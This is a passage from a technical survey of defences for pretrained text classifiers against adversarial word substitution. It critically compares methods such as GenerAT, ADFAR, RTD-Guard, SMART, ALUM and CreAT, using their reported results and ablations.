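The comparison with MI4D is the most reliable because Yang, Yang and colleagues ran both methods themselves. They copied most of the other results from earlier papers, which may have used different limits on the attack. For example, they list FreeLB++ at 42.2% on SST-2. Zhu, Gu and colleagues obtained a similar result, but they limited the attack so strictly that plain BERT still scored 32.8% rather than 4.6%.

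Yang, Yang and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 examples that they describe as already successfully attacked. If the attacks were made only against an undefended model, the results measure how well DDM handles existing altered texts, but not how well it resists an attacker who can query the defended model. Such an attacker could learn to use only common replacement words, which the frequency filter would be less likely to mask.

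## Tests of losses that detect replaced words

A detection loss trains the encoder to tell original words from replaced ones, much as RTD does in pretraining. DDM masks rare words but doesn't train the encoder to make this distinction. Researchers have added detection losses to both fine-tuning and pretraining, and have also used a ready-made RTD discriminator as a separate detector.

### How GenerAT trains a classifier

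GenerAT, which Zhao and Mao introduced in 2023, uses both networks from RTD pretraining. The discriminator becomes the classifier's backbone, and the generator, which developers normally throw away, produces the altered texts. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It runs the text $x$ through the classifier, computes the loss $J$ for the correct label $y$, and backpropagates to the token embeddings. The perturbation is $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$, so every number in the embeddings moves up or down by $\epsilon$.
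2. It masks some of the tokens at random and gives the masked text to the generator, adding the same $\eta$ to the embeddings. This is possible because the generator and the classifier share an embedding layer.
3. It samples a word from the generator's predictions for each masked position and puts these words into the original text. The result is the altered text $\hat{x}$.
4. It trains the classifier on $x$ and $\hat{x}$ together.

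The weights change only in the last step. Here the gradient only shifts the generator's predictions, and the classifier trains on real words, whereas PGD trains on perturbed embeddings that need not match any word. The attack also takes much less compute than TextFooler's search.

The full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_{\text{PTD}}L_{\text{PTD}}+\lambda_{\text{SKL}}L_{\text{SKL}}.$$

The task loss is the usual classification loss on the original text. The second term is the loss for perturbed-token detection (PTD), in which a small added layer estimates whether each token of the altered text is original or replaced:

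$$L_{\text{PTD}}=-\sum_i \log p\big(\text{correct answer for token } i \mid \hat{x}\big).$$

The third term is a consistency loss, the symmetric KL divergence between the classifier's predictions for the two texts:

$$L_{\text{SKL}}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)+D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{x})\,\|\,p(x)\big).$$

It is zero when the two predictions are identical. Zhao and Mao set $\lambda_{\text{PTD}}=1.5$ and $\lambda_{\text{SKL}}=4$.

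The paper's example is the sentence "I like this funny movie", whose label is positive. The program masks "like", "funny" and "movie", and the generator supplies "enjoy", "funny" and "film", producing "I enjoy this funny film". The correct answers for its tokens, in order, are original, replaced, original, original, replaced. As in RTD, "funny" counts as original because the generator restored the same word.

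To put numbers on this, suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 95% for the original sentence and 70% for the altered one. The task loss is $-\ln 0.95=0.05$. With two classes, the consistency loss is

$$(0.95-0.70)\,\ln\frac{0.95\times0.30}{0.70\times0.05}=0.52.$$

If the detection layer assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the correct answers for the five tokens, the detection loss is 1.64. The total loss is $0.05+1.5\times1.64+4\times0.52$, or about 4.6. The task loss of 0.05 is only about 1% of the total because the classifier already handles the original sentence well.

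The correct label affects the prediction for the altered text only indirectly, through the consistency loss, which relies on the two texts having the same meaning. Zhao and Mao don't check that they do, partly to save time and partly because a suitable threshold differs between datasets. In one of their examples, a pair of questions is about an astronaut dying on the International Space Station. After the replacements, one question is about dying on Mars and the other is about the "International Flight Station". The two questions are no longer equivalent, but the consistency loss still pushes the classifier towards its original answer. The detection loss meanwhile trains the encoder to identify the replaced words. A later section examines whether this conflicts with the consistency loss.

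### What each loss adds

Zhao and Mao removed parts of GenerAT to measure what each contributes, using DeBERTaV3-large on the public development sets of AdvGLUE. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row, calculated from the others, shows by how many percentage points the gain from the full method exceeds the sum of the two separate gains.

| Training | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
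|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 59.2 | 69.3 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 79.0 | 66.9 |
| Attack and consistency loss | 62.1 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 83.9 | 71.1 |
| Detection loss | 65.4 | 78.2 | 71.9 | 67.8 | 85.2 | 73.7 |
| All | 69.6 | 89.7 | 78.5 | 73.6 | 88.9 | 80.1 |
| Extra gain from combining | +1.3 | +5.2 | +2.3 | +3.5 | −1.2 | +2.2 |

On average, the attack with the consistency loss adds 4.2 points and the detection loss adds 6.8. The full method adds 13.2 points, more than the 11.0-point sum of the two gains.

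These development sets are small. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, list 148 examples for SST-2, 78 for QQP (detecting duplicate questions), 121 for MNLI, 148 for QNLI and 81 for RTE. The standard error of GenerAT's score on SST-2 is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.696\times0.304}{148}}=0.038,$$

or 3.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 77%. The average over the five tasks is more precise, with a standard error of 1.6 points. A gain of 13.2 points is too large to come from the choice of test examples.

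The extra 2.2 points are much less certain. They depend on four averages, and the standard error would be about 3.7 points if the errors in those averages were independent. The actual standard error is probably lower because all four models answered the same questions, but the extra gain on QQP is only four question pairs. The results are good evidence that the losses don't cancel each other out on this backbone, but weak evidence that they reinforce each other.

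The ablation also doesn't show how much the gradient contributes to GenerAT, although it is the most distinctive part of the method. Zhao and Mao always add the attack and the consistency loss together, and they don't test a generator that receives no gradient. The version with only the detection loss presumably uses ordinary replacements like those in RTD, since detection needs replaced words, and it does better than the version with the gradient and the consistency loss.

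The way GenerAT's settings were chosen probably makes its results look better than they would on new examples. The paper tests five values of $\lambda_{\text{PTD}}$ and eight of $\lambda_{\text{SKL}}$ on an AdvGLUE development set, apparently RTE, and lists separate learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs for the best performance on each task. The reported scores come from the same development sets. All five of GenerAT's scores also correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, such as 103 of 148 on SST-2, while four of the five scores for plain fine-tuning don't. The paper may therefore compare single runs of GenerAT with averages over several plain runs, but it doesn't give the number of runs.

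### The effect of the backbone

Zhao and Mao report that GenerAT, which uses DeBERTaV3-large, nearly doubles the accuracy of earlier defences on AdvGLUE. The best of these, Match-Tuning, averages 45.7% but uses BERT-large. Plain fine-tuning scores 41.8% with BERT-large and 66.9% with DeBERTaV3-large. The change of backbone therefore accounts for 25.1 of the 38.3 points between plain BERT-large and GenerAT, and the training method accounts for the other 13.2. The comparison includes FreeLB only on BERT-base, where it raises the average from 38.6% to 40.7%. Its effect on DeBERTaV3-large is unclear, especially since PGD's effect differed so much between backbones in Wang and Lin's benchmark.

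GenerAT also beat the early 2023 version of ChatGPT, by 80.1% to 70.1%. Wang and colleagues had tested ChatGPT without any training examples for the tasks, whereas GenerAT trains on each task's full training set. When Zhao and Mao ran GPT-3.5-turbo themselves with the same prompts, it averaged 48.7%, and it scored 29.5% on QQP, compared with 82.0% in Wang and colleagues' test. Because two tests of similar models differed so much, the comparison is weak evidence for the value of GenerAT's losses.

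GenerAT averaged 56.5% with xsmall, the smallest DeBERTaV3 backbone, which is 10.4 points lower than plain fine-tuning of the large version. Zhao and Mao don't give a result for plain fine-tuning of xsmall, so it's unclear how much GenerAT helped the small model, if at all.

They also attacked GenerAT with TextFooler. Its accuracy under attack was 75.6% on IMDb and 44.0% on AG News, compared with 54.3% and 42.4% for the best earlier defence they list on each dataset. They copied the earlier results from other papers and, again, don't show how DeBERTaV3 does without the defence.

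### Does GenerAT lower clean accuracy?

Zhao and Mao conclude that GenerAT doesn't sacrifice performance on clean data, but their table of clean results omits plain fine-tuning. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) reports plain fine-tuning results for the same backbone on the same GLUE development sets. Both papers label the scores below as accuracy, in per cent. MNLI has two development sets, a "matched" one with the same kinds of text as the training data and a "mismatched" one with other kinds.

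| Training | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 96.9 | 93.0 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| GenerAT | 96.3 | 89.7 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 95.5 | 89.9 |
| Difference | −0.6 | −3.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −2.8 |

GenerAT scores lower on every set, by 1.3 points on average. The differences on SST-2 (about five sentences) and RTE (about eight sentence pairs) could be due to chance. The QQP development set has about 40,000 question pairs, so a drop of 3.3 points there is far too large to be sampling error.

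The QQP figure may be wrong, however. It is identical to GenerAT's score on the adversarial version of QQP, which suggests a copying error. Zhao and Mao could also have mistakenly listed F1, GLUE's second measure for QQP, instead of accuracy. On the adversarial questions, their F1 score is 2.7 points lower than their accuracy, so this mix-up could explain most of the gap. Without QQP, the average loss is 0.9 points.

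The two groups also tuned their models for different purposes. He and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and dropout rates for the best clean score on each task, while Zhao and Mao chose settings that did well on AdvGLUE. Some of the difference may therefore come from tuning rather than the added losses. The added losses probably lower clean scores by around half a point on most tasks, which is small compared with the gain of 13.2 points on AdvGLUE. A fair test would fine-tune both versions with the same hyperparameter search.

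### ADFAR: detection as a switch

A detector can also select which texts need further treatment before classification. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) use one this way in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*. Their method, ADFAR, adds a second small classifier to the encoder, which labels each whole text as attacked or not attacked. If the label is "not attacked", the first prediction stands. Otherwise, the program replaces some of the words with synonyms and classifies the text again.

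The swapping procedure, frequency-aware randomisation, changes about 30% of the words. It selects rare words first, then makes up the rest with random words, excluding very common function words. It replaces each selected word with a random choice from the 10 most frequent of its 20 closest synonyms. This can undo an attack that relies on rare words, and it disrupts the attacker's search because the same text may get a different answer each time.

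Bao and colleagues run TextFooler on the training set and combine the altered texts with the originals. The detector learns to tell altered texts from originals. The classifier trains on both, and on randomised copies of them, to make it less sensitive to swapped words. The total loss adds the classification and detection losses with equal weights.

The parts were added to BERT one at a time. The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under TextFooler, as percentages averaged over five runs.

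| Training | MR | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.2 / 16.9 | 93.1 / 39.8 |
| With texts altered by TextFooler | 85.6 / 34.6 | 92.6 / 48.8 |
| With randomisation of every text | 85.0 / 72.8 | 90.6 / 82.6 |
| With the detector (full ADFAR) | 86.6 / 66.0 | 92.3 / 73.8 |

Randomisation provides most of the robustness but lowers clean accuracy, by 2.0 points on SST-2. The detector restores most of the lost clean accuracy because unattacked texts are usually not randomised. But it also lowers robust accuracy, by 6.8 points on MR and 8.8 on SST-2. In GenerAT, by contrast, adding detection raised accuracy on attacked texts.

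The detector's error rates explain much of this. On a sample of 500 clean and 500 attacked MR reviews, it caught 84% of the attacked reviews and wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean ones (calculated from its precision and recall). If accuracy on attacked reviews is 72.8% when the program randomises them and 34.6% when it doesn't, the expected accuracy is $0.84\times72.8+0.16\times34.6=66.7$, close to the 66.0 that Bao and colleagues measured. The same calculation for SST-2 gives 79.2, higher than the measured 73.8, so the detector may do worse on that dataset against an attack that can query the whole system.

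The ablation doesn't include a version with the detection loss but without randomisation, so these results don't show whether learning to detect attacks makes the encoder itself more robust. The clean accuracy of 86.6% on MR is only about 0.4 percentage points higher than plain BERT's.

On IMDb, which has longer texts, ADFAR raised robust accuracy from 12.4% to 89.2% and clean accuracy from 92.4% to 92.8%. On MNLI, robust accuracy rose from 11.3% to 67.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.6%, so the claim of no sacrifice in the paper's title holds for some tasks but not others. With ELECTRA as the backbone, clean accuracy on SST-2 rose from 94.2% to 95.0% and robust accuracy from 40.4% to 83.0%.

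The defence also worked against two attacks that were not used in its training. On MR, BERT's robust accuracy rose from 34.2% to 74.2% under PWWS and from 21.3% to 70.4% under a genetic algorithm that searches for substitutions. Both attacks swap words for synonyms, as TextFooler does, so the test doesn't cover misspellings or inserted text. ADFAR takes only 15% longer than plain BERT to process each review.

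### CLINE: detection during pretraining

A model that ignores every small edit will also ignore edits that change the meaning. In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) tested for this with contrast sets, which are test examples that people edited slightly to change the correct label. FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy on texts altered by TextFooler from 88.7% to 91.9% on IMDb and from 48.6% to 56.1% on SNLI. On the contrast sets, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.8% to 87.7% for IMDb and from 73.0% to 71.4% for SNLI. RoBERTa showed the same pattern, with smaller drops of 0.4 and 0.6 points on the contrast sets.

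Clean accuracy alone may not reveal this drawback, because ordinary test sets contain few pairs of texts that differ by one decisive word. CLINE is meant to reduce it by training the encoder on both kinds of edit before fine-tuning. A program makes two altered versions of each sentence. The first has about 40% of its tokens replaced with synonyms, more general terms or different word forms. The second has about 20% replaced with antonyms or random words, for example changing a "fictional" superhero to a "real-life" one.

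Starting from RoBERTa-base, Wang, Ding and colleagues trained for another 30,000 steps on Wikipedia and books with three losses: MLM, RTD on both altered versions, and a contrastive loss,

$$L_{\text{cts}}=-\log\frac{e^{h\cdot h_{\text{syn}}}}{e^{h\cdot h_{\text{syn}}}+e^{h\cdot h_{\text{ant}}}}.$$

Here $h$, $h_{\text{syn}}$ and $h_{\text{ant}}$ are the vectors that represent the original sentence, the version with synonyms and the version with antonyms. If the dot products of $h$ with $h_{\text{syn}}$ and $h_{\text{ant}}$ are 3 and 1, the loss is 0.13, and if they are equal, it is 0.69. The encoder reduces the loss by making the original more similar to the version with synonyms than to the one with antonyms. Unlike a consistency loss, which only pulls texts together, this loss also pushes some apart.

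The gains in robustness were small. The table gives accuracy in per cent on texts that TextFooler had altered in advance.

| Model | IMDb | AG News | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 93.9 | 91.9 | 79.7 | 55.1 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 95.2 | 93.5 | 81.0 | 58.1 |
| CLINE | 94.7 | 92.3 | 80.4 | 55.4 |
| CLINE with FreeLB | 95.9 | 94.2 | 82.1 | 58.7 |

CLINE alone adds 0.3 to 0.8 points, and on every dataset it adds less than FreeLB. Using CLINE in pretraining and FreeLB in fine-tuning gives roughly the sum of the two gains, so CLINE's detection and contrastive losses don't seem to interfere with later adversarial training. The accuracies are far higher than in tests where TextFooler attacks the model directly, because here the attack could not adapt to the model under test.

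Clean accuracy also rose, from 93.6% to 94.5% on IMDb and from 90.8% to 91.3% on SNLI. To see what RTD contributes, Wang, Ding and colleagues removed it and tested the model on two further tasks. In PERSPECTRUM, the model decides whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, and in BoolQ it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. The "both" columns give the share of cases in which the model gets both the original and its contrast version right.

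| Model | PERSPECTRUM, clean | Contrast | Both | BoolQ, clean | Contrast | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 80.6 | 78.8 | 65.0 | 69.6 | 60.6 | 43.9 |
| CLINE without RTD | 81.1 | 78.3 | 68.9 | 72.5 | 63.0 | 46.6 |
| CLINE | 81.6 | 80.2 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 47.8 |

They conclude that the improvement comes mainly from the contrastive loss. On PERSPECTRUM, though, RTD accounted for 3.3 of the 7.2 points gained in the "both" column and for half of the gain in clean accuracy. RTD mattered more when labelled data were scarce. With 1% of the training set, removing it lowered clean accuracy by 4.1 points on PERSPECTRUM and 1.9 on BoolQ.

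RTD therefore appears to help clean accuracy here, but this evidence has limits. Wang, Ding and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by its score on the contrast test set, which favours runs that did well by chance. They also didn't repeat the ablation on texts altered by TextFooler, so RTD's share of the small gain in robustness is unknown. Plain RoBERTa had no extra pretraining, so some of the difference between it and CLINE may come from CLINE's additional MLM steps.

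### RTD-Guard: detection without joint training

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, leave the classifier alone and use an RTD discriminator as a separate detector. They take ELECTRA-large exactly as its developers released it and don't train it on attacks or on the task. The program masks the five tokens that the discriminator considers most likely to be replacements. It then compares the classifier's confidence in its original answer $c$ before and after masking:

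$$S=\big(f(x)_c-f(x_{\text{masked}})_c\big)^2.$$

The program flags the text as attacked if $S$ exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3. The idea is that an attacked text has barely crossed the decision boundary and depends on a few carefully chosen words, while the prediction for an ordinary text should stay the same without its oddest words.

In one example, an attack changes "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. The classifier switches from science and technology (97% confidence) to world news (54%). After the program masks the suspicious tokens, the classifier returns to science and technology (96%). Its confidence in world news has fallen from 54% to at most 4%, so $S$ is at least 0.25 and the program flags the text.

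Zhu, Li and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on AG News, IMDb and Yelp with four word-substitution attacks on BERT. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of clean texts, it detected between 96.3% and 100% of the attacked texts. With a smaller ELECTRA of 14 million parameters, it still detected at least 90.9%.

A detector based on word frequency did much worse when the replacements were ordinary words. Against BAE, it found only 62% to 65% of the attacked texts, compared with about 98% for RTD-Guard. This supports the concern that an attacker could get past DDM's frequency filter by choosing common words.

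RTD-Guard also beat GradMask, a detector that uses the classifier's gradients to choose which words to mask, in most of the tests. This is probably because gradients identify the words that matter most for the prediction. In a clean review, these may be the adjectives that express the sentiment, and masking them changes the prediction and causes a false alarm. The discriminator flags words that don't fit the context, which in clean text are more often names and rare words. Masking more words lowered GradMask's performance, while RTD-Guard's stayed stable or improved.

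Since the classifier's weights don't change, detection can't lower the accuracy of its answers on clean text, but it does produce false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments on a website are attacks. A detector that finds 98% of attacks and flags 10% of clean comments will catch 98 attacks and flag 990 ordinary comments, so only 9% of its warnings will be correct. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged texts. Sending them to a human moderator would be expensive, but classifying them again automatically, as ADFAR does, would cost much less.

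RTD-Guard also slows classification. It needed 35.3 seconds for 2,444 news items, four times as long as the classifier alone, because it runs the classifier twice and the large discriminator once. A detector by Tuck and Verma likewise avoids retraining the classifier. It masks important words and measures how much the text's embedding changes, but unlike RTD-Guard it needs a small trained network to interpret the changes.

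The attacks in these tests targeted BERT without the detector. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could use the freely available ELECTRA discriminator to reject any replacement it flags. Zhu, Li and colleagues didn't test such an attack. They also measured only detection, not the accuracy of the final answers, so their results can't be compared directly with GenerAT's 80.1% on AdvGLUE.

RTD-Guard shows that an RTD discriminator can locate many replaced words without further training. DeBERTaV3 learned the same skill in pretraining, and ordinary fine-tuning may weaken it, since training on sentiment labels does little to reinforce it. Another possible explanation for GenerAT's gains is therefore that its detection loss works mainly by preserving this skill. If so, the loss should help less on BERT, which never learned to detect replacements, but Zhao and Mao tested only DeBERTaV3 backbones.

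## Tests of losses that keep predictions or representations stable

GenerAT pairs its detection loss with a consistency loss, and its gains may come partly from preserving what the encoder learned in pretraining. Other researchers have tested consistency and preservation without word detection. Some train the model to give the same prediction when its embeddings change slightly. Others try to keep the encoder's output vectors, or the information in them, close to the pretrained encoder's.

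### SMART

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, fine-tune an encoder with two stability terms:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_s\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),f_\theta(X)\big)+\mu\,\ell_s\big(f_\theta(X),f_{\tilde\theta}(X)\big).$$

Here $f_\theta(X)$ is the list of predicted probabilities, $\ell_s$ is the symmetric KL divergence (also used in GenerAT), and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any number in the embeddings. The middle term is the consistency loss. It needs no label because its inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, in any direction. TRADES uses a similar penalty for images, and *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) had already applied a label-free version to text to learn from unlabelled examples.

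Suppose a model gives a negative review a 60% chance of being positive. An ordinary attack raises that probability, and the adversarial loss then trains the model to predict "negative" despite the attack. The consistency loss only trains the model to make similar predictions on the clean and perturbed inputs, even though both may be wrong. The search for a perturbation that increases the consistency loss has to start from a random perturbation, because at $\delta=0$ the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

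The last term penalizes differences between the model's current predictions and those made with $\tilde\theta$, a running average of the weights from recent updates. This discourages sudden changes, but because the average moves with the model, the term doesn't keep the model close to its pretrained state.

SMART raised BERT-base's clean accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 85.6%, and on RTE, a task of the same kind with much less data, from 63.5% to 71.2%. Jiang and colleagues then removed each term in turn. On MNLI, the consistency loss alone gave 85.4% and the drift term alone 84.8%, so the consistency loss accounted for most of the gain. On RTE, the consistency loss alone gave 71.2% and the drift term alone 70.8%, so each produced all or nearly all of the gain by itself. Perhaps both prevent the same overfitting on a small dataset. Some of the gain could also come from the search over learning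 rates, batch sizes and $\lambda$.

Jiang and colleagues published a surprisingly small perturbation limit. Each number in a token's embedding may change by only 0.00001, so the perturbation to a 20-token sentence in BERT-base can have a length of at most about 0.0012, compared with FreeLB's 0.6 for sentiment. A consistency loss shrinks with the square of the perturbation. If the model is undecided between two classes and its log-odds change by at most 1 per unit of length, the penalty is at most about 0.0000004. For the penalty to add 0.01 to the loss at the largest weight they tried ($\lambda=5$), the log-odds would have to change about 70 times as fast. Either BERT's log-odds change that fast for some inputs, or the published settings don't fully describe the code.

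### ALUM and adversarial pretraining

Liu and colleagues moved the consistency loss into pretraining. Their method, ALUM, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\delta}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),f_\theta(X)\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the hidden word during pretraining and the task label during fine-tuning. The label-free form suits MLM because a blank often has several good answers. If the program masks the last word of "the plot was thin", then "weak" is also a sensible prediction, and a labelled adversarial loss would punish it. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha=10$ for pretraining and $\alpha=1$ for fine-tuning. They dropped SMART's drift term and instead began with ordinary pretraining, adding the consistency loss only for the second half of the steps.

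Adversarial steps take longer, so Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps instead of 1 million, which took roughly as long as ALUM. They then fine-tuned all three models in the ordinary way. The table gives F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, for SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) and for its adversarial version, which adds a distracting sentence to the passage. The other columns give accuracy in per cent. ANLI contains inference questions that people wrote to fool a model, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a description.

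| Pretraining of BERT-base | SQuAD 1.1 | MNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | ANLI | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 84.5 | 54.0 | 47.4 | 39.5 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 85.0 | 56.2 | 47.8 | 40.3 |
| ALUM | 90.8 | 85.8 | 60.4 | 50.1 | 44.0 |

ALUM scored about 1 point higher than the longer-trained BERT on the two ordinary tests and 2.3 to 4.2 points higher on the harder ones. Extra training alone explains about half of ALUM's total gain on SQuAD, but much less on ANLI and HellaSwag.

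RoBERTa had already been trained on far more text. Another 100,000 ordinary pretraining steps barely changed RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MNLI (from 90.2% to 90.3%), while the same number of ALUM steps raised it to 90.9%. Liu and colleagues also report a gain of 7.3 points on the ANLI test set, from 49.7% to 57.0%. The size of this gain is doubtful because Jiang and colleagues give plain RoBERTa's test score as 53.7%, which Liu and colleagues list as its development score. On the development set, the gain is 4.0 points. SMART, which changes only the fine-tuning, reached 57.1% on the test set, so adversarial pretraining had no clear advantage over it on ANLI.

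Liu and colleagues suggest that robustness and clean accuracy improved together because pretraining uses unlabelled data, or because perturbed embeddings stay close to those of real text. Later measurements by Altinisik and colleagues give some support to the second explanation. These tests all use hard questions fixed in advance instead of attacking the trained model, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy under an attack such as TextFooler.

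### What later comparisons found

One early challenge to SMART concerned the search for the worst perturbation. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, kept its consistency loss but replaced the search with random noise. The method, R3F, penalises

$$\ell_s\big(f_\theta(X),f_\theta(X+z)\big),$$

where $z$ is normal or uniform noise. With RoBERTa-large, the best of ten R3F runs matched SMART's 91.1% on MNLI. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, ordinary fine-tuning costs the equivalent of three forward passes per update, R3F four and SMART at least six.

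Aghajanyan and colleagues' results suggest that SMART's gains in clean accuracy come from smoothing the predictions and don't require an adversary. They measured only performance on ordinary tasks, so their results don't show whether random noise protects against attacks.

Wang and colleagues found that SMART lowered BERT's average score on AdvGLUE from 33.68 to 30.29 but raised RoBERTa-large's from 50.21 to 53.71. RoBERTa's gain came from one task, RTE, where accuracy rose from 45.39% to 70.39%. Its average over the other four tasks fell from 51.4 to 49.5. SMART raised RoBERTa's accuracy on texts with words swapped for similar ones from 56.54% to 62.93%, but lowered it on texts with added distractions from 41.89% to 40.13%.

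The same benchmark shows why published scores are a weak basis for ranking these methods. *InfoBERT* (2020) compares its method with SMART and ALUM using the best results reported in their papers, because rerunning them would take too much computation. When Wang and colleagues trained the models themselves, RoBERTa with InfoBERT averaged 46.04 on AdvGLUE, below both SMART and plain RoBERTa.

Consistency losses can also weaken adversarial training on real word substitutions. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) tested several losses from image research on three news-topic classifiers. TRADES did significantly worse than standard adversarial training, and only adversarial logit pairing did better. Adversarial logit pairing keeps the labelled loss on the altered text and also pulls the class scores of the original and altered texts together. TRADES has no labelled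 loss on the altered text, which may explain its worse results, but the comparison doesn't isolate this difference.

The paraphrase training that Tamber and colleagues found only weakly helpful also used a consistency loss, the squared difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase. Another of their losses penalises an altered text only if it scores higher than the original. This suits retrieval, where an attacker wants to raise a text's score, and it lets the model lower the score when an edit has damaged the text.

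### CreAT: an attack on the encoder's output

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, change the attack and leave the training loss almost alone. Their method, CreAT, searches for

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)-\tau\,S\big[h(X),h(X+\delta)\big],$$

where $h$ is the encoder's output and $S$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The attack therefore tries both to raise the loss and to turn the output vectors away from their clean directions. With $\tau=0$ it is ordinary PGD.

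Suppose one perturbation raises the loss to 1.2 and leaves a similarity of 0.95, while another raises it to 1.0 and leaves a similarity of 0.60. PGD selects the first because its loss is higher. With $\tau=1$, subtracting the similarity from the loss gives scores of 0.25 and 0.40, so CreAT selects the second.

For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It runs the clean text through the model and keeps the encoder's output.
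2. It takes one or two PGD steps in the embeddings, following the gradient of the combined score instead of the loss alone.
3. It updates the weights to reduce the average of the clean loss and the loss at $\delta^*$.

In its last step, CreAT trains the model only to answer correctly after the attack has moved the encoder's output vectors. This step does not use the similarity term, and CreAT never trains the encoder to keep those vectors fixed.

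Wu and colleagues compared CreAT with other methods on BERT-base, using the same limit of $\epsilon=0.1$. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. RACE tests reading comprehension, DREAM tests understanding of dialogues, and AlphaNLI tests the ability to choose the most plausible explanation of an event.

| Training | MNLI | HellaSwag | RACE | DREAM | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
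| Plain fine-tuning | 84.3 | 39.4 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.2 | 36.0 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 64.9 |
| FreeLB | 85.5 | 39.8 | 62.8 | 64.1 | 65.3 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 39.2 | 63.3 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| CreAT | 85.3 | 40.5 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 67.0 |

All four methods improved clean accuracy on MNLI by about the same amount. On RACE, every method except CreAT lost at least 2 points, while CreAT gained 2.7. The effect on clean accuracy therefore depends on the task, even with the same backbone and perturbation limit. Most studies test only sentiment and inference, so they can miss this variation.

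Part of the drop in accuracy on HellaSwag may come from the step size. FreeLB scored 39.8% with steps of 0.001 but 36.6% with steps of 0.1, close to the 36.0% from ordinary adversarial training. Wu and colleagues tried several step sizes, but they list 0.1 as the final setting for every task. Smaller steps might have prevented most of the drop from ordinary adversarial training, but they would not explain why CreAT does better than plain fine-tuning.

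The similarity term alone doesn't improve accuracy on every task. Training with an attack that maximized only the change in the encoder's output, and not the loss, gave 83.5% accuracy on MNLI, below plain fine-tuning. On DREAM and AlphaNLI, it reached 65.0% and 65.7%, better than ordinary adversarial training but worse than full CreAT, which scored 66.4% and 67.1% in the same experiment.

### Do ordinary attacks miss the encoder?

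Wu and colleagues explain the differences between tasks this way: ordinary attacks fool the classifier but barely affect the encoder, so the classifier becomes robust while the encoder learns little. While training on four tasks, they tracked the loss under attack and the similarity between the encoder's clean and perturbed outputs for the most disturbed token in each text. They averaged both over the first 20% of training.

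Ordinary attacks produced the highest loss on all four tasks. On MNLI and SST-2, where adversarial training raised accuracy, these attacks also changed the encoder's output a lot. On HellaSwag, they changed it no more than random noise did, and on DREAM only slightly more. CreAT changed the output the most on every task.

These measurements show that an attack can raise the loss sharply while barely changing the direction of the output vectors, but they don't show that the encoder was unaffected. The attack perturbs the embeddings, and the classifier's only input is the encoder's output, so the prediction can change only if that output changes. Suppose the output is $(10,\,0.1)$ and the classifier uses only the sign of the second number. Changing the output to $(10,\,-0.1)$ reverses the prediction, yet the cosine similarity between the two outputs is 0.9998. High similarity may mean only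 that the attack changed the output in the one direction that affects the prediction.

The evidence for a link between similarity and accuracy comes from four tasks, which also differ in text length, answer format and difficulty. DREAM fits this link poorly. The attack hardly changed the encoder's output, but adversarial training raised accuracy by 0.8 points in the main comparison, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

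CreAT itself is better evidence, because it changes the attack deliberately and accuracy improves on the harder tasks. But the new term also makes the attack raise the loss less, so the benefit could come partly from a milder attack. The MNLI ablation is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that moving the encoder's output is enough to produce a gain.

### Continued pretraining with CreAT

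If this explanation is right, CreAT should be especially useful in pretraining, because developers keep the encoder and discard the layer that predicts masked words. Wu and colleagues continued pretraining BERT-base with several methods, using the same number of steps for each, and then fine-tuned the resulting models normally. PAWS-QQP and PAWS-Wiki test whether a model can recognise paraphrases among sentence pairs that share most of their words.

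| Continued pretraining | HellaSwag | PAWS-QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
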